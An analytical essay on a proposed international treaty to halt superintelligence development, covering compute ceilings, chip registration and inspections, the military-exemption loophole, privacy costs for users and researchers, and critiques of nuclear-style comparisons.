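The draft would forbid training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Companies had already exceeded the proposed ceiling: DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

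Inspectors would enforce the limit by tracking chips. Owners could keep them, but they would have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia. Sixteen of these cost about $500,000 in 2025, which few private individuals would spend. By the authors' estimate, they would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations. Reaching the ceiling would take a hundred times as long:

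7.3 days × 100 = 730 days, or two years

Governments would have 120 days to register their chips. Inspectors could then install cameras, measure electricity use, and verify owners' declarations by rerunning some of the jobs they had declared. The technical body would test the models from approved training runs. It could publish details if its head thought this might be necessary to reduce the risk of extinction.

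A state accused of a breach would have five days to explain itself. The Council could then demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, Article XII would let any member sabotage a project by hacking, seize its chips or destroy them by military action, even in a country outside the treaty. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the danger was over, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but the United States and China could presumably each block a finding against itself.

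Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in 2025 as precedents for using force. In both cases outsiders knew less afterwards, because Iraq kept UNSCOM's inspectors out and the IAEA lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium. A government that bombed a data centre might likewise not know whether copies of the AI model survived elsewhere.

The paper also lists smaller steps that governments could take now, including an AI hotline between Washington and Beijing. In September 2026, the two governments agreed on a similar measure, an incident alert system.

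### The defence-ministry loophole

If a limit on dangerous AI exempts armed forces, a company can escape it by moving the project to a defence ministry. The engineers and chips could stay where they are under a new contract. Leading American AI companies already hold defence contracts, and China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages companies and the armed forces to share technology.

Even a small exemption would be enough. On the same assumptions as before, 100 exempt chips could reach the treaty's ceiling in about four months:

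730 days × 16 ÷ 100 = 117 days

Supporters of a civilian agency reply that military agreements will take longer to negotiate, and that inspectors can practise on civilian AI in the meantime. This is a good reason to begin with civilian rules if the aim is safer products, but a much weaker one if the aim is to stop anyone from building a particular kind of system, because the most determined builder may well be a government.

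A limit that covers armed forces requires access that states have rarely granted. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear case in which the major powers held back a potent military technology that they could not easily replace. The chemical weapons ban fits this pattern because armies had other weapons to use.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how limited such access can be. US inspectors watched every truck that left a Soviet missile plant, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (Uppsala University, 2026). They could weigh the larger vehicles and X-ray some of them, but could not go inside the plants. This worked because missiles had to leave through the gate, whereas an AI model can leave over a network and can be dangerous even if it never leaves.

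Scher and colleagues try to close the loophole with lighter checks. Their limits apply to everyone, but sites that matter for national security could have more automated monitoring and admit foreign inspectors to fewer areas. They acknowledge that other members might find this unfair. They also do not explain how lighter checks fit with their rule that American and Chinese inspectors must be present to approve a medium-sized training run. That rule would give a Chinese official a veto over the Pentagon's training runs, which the US government would be unlikely to accept.

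Under the AI draft, a challenge inspection would need the consent of the whole Council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own armed forces. The chemical weapons treaty gives an accused state no vote on such an inspection. The two countries with the most computing power would therefore be better protected from inspection than everyone else. The draft relies on their intelligence services and on whistleblowers to catch what inspectors miss.

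### One data centre with two kinds of tenant

Suppose a company runs a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips. A hospital group and a chatbot company rent 7,000 of them. The defence ministry rents the other 3,000, officially to sort satellite pictures, but it secretly begins training a general-purpose model. Its chips could reach the ceiling of 10^24 operations in four days:

730 days × 16 ÷ 3,000 = 3.9 days

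| Proposal | Civilian tenants | Defence ministry |
|---|---|---|
| "CERN for AI" | May rent spare capacity | No rule |
| Treaty body for civilian AI | Safety standards and monitoring | Outside |
| Agency on the nuclear model | Inspection | Outside if the state is exempt |
| Agency on the chemical model | Inspection | Inspection under managed access |
| Treaty to stop superintelligence | Full monitoring | Lighter monitoring |

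In the first case, the European laboratory would own the building. The laboratory's plan offers spare capacity to private customers, so the ministry might have to rent through a contractor. If the laboratory adopted CERN's ban on military work, it would have to refuse both the ministry and the contractor.

If a chatbot company used 7,000 chips in a data center and a defense ministry used the other 3,000, a treaty body for civilian AI could inspect the 7,000 and find no violation. It would have no right to ask what the 3,000 were doing, even if the company had moved a forbidden training run onto them. Inspectors could record how many chips each tenant had, which would show whether the military share grew. But the ministry would need only a small part of the data center, so the record might not reveal much.

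Under the treaty on superintelligence, the register would cover all 10,000 chips. The ministry could give inspectors some evidence that it was not training large models without showing them its pictures. At least with the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does. Slow network cables between the chips would therefore let the ministry sort pictures but make large-scale training impractical. Inspectors would need to check only the cables, an arrangement similar to managed access in a chemical plant.

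If the ministry refused even that, the technical body could order that the chips stay switched off. In the United States or China, though, the government could veto the order.

Inspections would be easier if military and civilian tenants were in different buildings. Inspectors at the civilian site would be less likely to come across military secrets, so the ministry would have less reason to object to them. The draft already asks governments to keep AI chips apart from other computers where possible, and cites the 1991 START treaty, which kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites. A similar rule could separate the tenants.

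### What monitoring would reveal about users

An inspector who counts chips learns almost nothing about the people who use them. Electricity readings show how busy a building is, and perhaps whether a model is being trained there, but not what users have typed.

Checking what the chips are doing is more intrusive. To rerun a job, inspectors need its input data. If the job was answering people's questions, that data includes the questions, which may concern an illness or a legal problem. Even a log of which customer used how many chips could reveal a company's plans. Scher and colleagues expect training data to include medical and bank records, so they would let officials see it only under supervision, log their access and forbid them to take storage devices away.

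However, the draft treaty also requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, which both countries would use in verification programmes built on their intelligence services. After the UNSCOM scandal, a UN panel recommended that intelligence should flow only to the inspectors, but the draft would formally require them to pass information to the two states. Another clause limits what inspectors may pass on to information relevant to the treaty, so the drafters would need to make clear which rule prevails.

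The reports on data centre use that Belfield proposes would reduce the danger if they gave only summary figures, such as the number of chips running and the size of the largest job. Inspectors would then ask for details only when the figures looked wrong. A company could still hide a forbidden run by splitting it into smaller jobs, so some closer checks would be needed.

Researchers would lose more privacy than ordinary users. The draft allows American and Chinese officials to interview people who have worked on restricted topics and monitor where they work. The paper estimates that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff. Governments would also have to prevent anyone from publishing or teaching prohibited research. The paper notes that American courts have never settled whether a similar rule on nuclear secrets violates free speech. In 1979 the US government dropped its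 case against a magazine that planned to describe how a hydrogen bomb works.

Whistleblowers get the most detailed protection. Anyone who reported a hidden data centre or a forbidden training run in good faith could remain anonymous. Employers could not enforce secrecy agreements against them, and member states would offer them and their families asylum. The IAEA's rules contain no comparable protections for whistleblowers.

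The draft requires no warrant for a search and gives individuals no right of appeal. Researchers may ask the technical body whether their work is restricted, and governments can complain about one another. But a person who loses a job or a computer because of a mistake would depend on national courts, which differ greatly in their independence from the government.

American law would also be an obstacle. Scher and colleagues cite the US chemical weapons act of 1998 as a precedent for binding companies to a treaty. But the act's warrant rule would be hard to combine with the draft AI treaty, which requires inspectors to be let in within 24 hours, far sooner than the chemical treaty does. That would leave a judge very little time to examine the evidence. Copying the president's power to refuse inspections would also reopen the defence-ministry loophole.

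Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse a system that centralises chips and tracks researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, since a company that built a superintelligence it could control might give a handful of people unrivalled power. That comparison depends on how likely one thinks superintelligence is, and it does little for a researcher whose government misuses the tracking in the meantime. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers and more transparency but leave most of the details open.

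### Whether nuclear comparisons fail for software

Critics object that AI is too unlike uranium for these proposals to work. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that the nuclear comparison raises false hopes of controlling the spread of models. The article also argues that the comparison draws attention to weapons at the expense of AI's economic uses.

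The most obvious difference between AI models and uranium is that models can be copied. An inspector can weigh uranium to check whether any is missing, but there is no equivalent check for a stolen model because copying it leaves the original in place. The defence analyst Paul Scharre told CyberScoop that one person leaking a model is enough to defeat controls on access to it.

Defenders reply that they would count chips, which nobody can copy. Training an advanced model takes thousands of these chips, and few companies can make them. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, produces about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty can recall models already released. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the proposed ceiling, and the draft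 would forbid only extensive further training of them.

This reply is convincing about training new models, but less so about using existing ones. In August 2025, the paper argued that models already in use were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence very much. That argument looks weaker now that AI does a growing share of the research at leading companies. If a finished model can help design its successor, inspectors must also check what it is being used for, which is harder to verify and reveals more about its users.

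CyberScoop also reports doubts about countries' incentive to join. The IAEA could offer help with nuclear power, which requires a great deal of money and expertise, but it is unclear whether AI poses similar obstacles. Carl Robichaud, a nuclear policy specialist, questioned whether sharing the benefits of AI needs an international agency at all. Scher and colleagues would offer access to chips as the incentive, since only members could buy or own large numbers of them. China would need this less than most countries because it is developing its own chip industry.

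Better software weakens the reply about chips over time. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a job that takes 16 chips two years would take them less than a month after three more years of progress:

730 days ÷ (3 × 3 × 3) = 27 days

As training methods improve and chips become more efficient, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. The proposal would restrict research in both areas to prevent this. These restrictions are the hardest of its rules to reconcile with free expression, but the chip limits would not stay useful without them.

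*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* suggests reconsidering an international monopoly, an idea many scholars and officials favoured for nuclear technology in the 1940s. Under this arrangement, a single international project would develop the most advanced AI. Monitoring could be less invasive, probably because any large project elsewhere would be a breach, whatever its purpose. But governments would give up some sovereignty and would still have to decide whether their armed forces could use what the project built.
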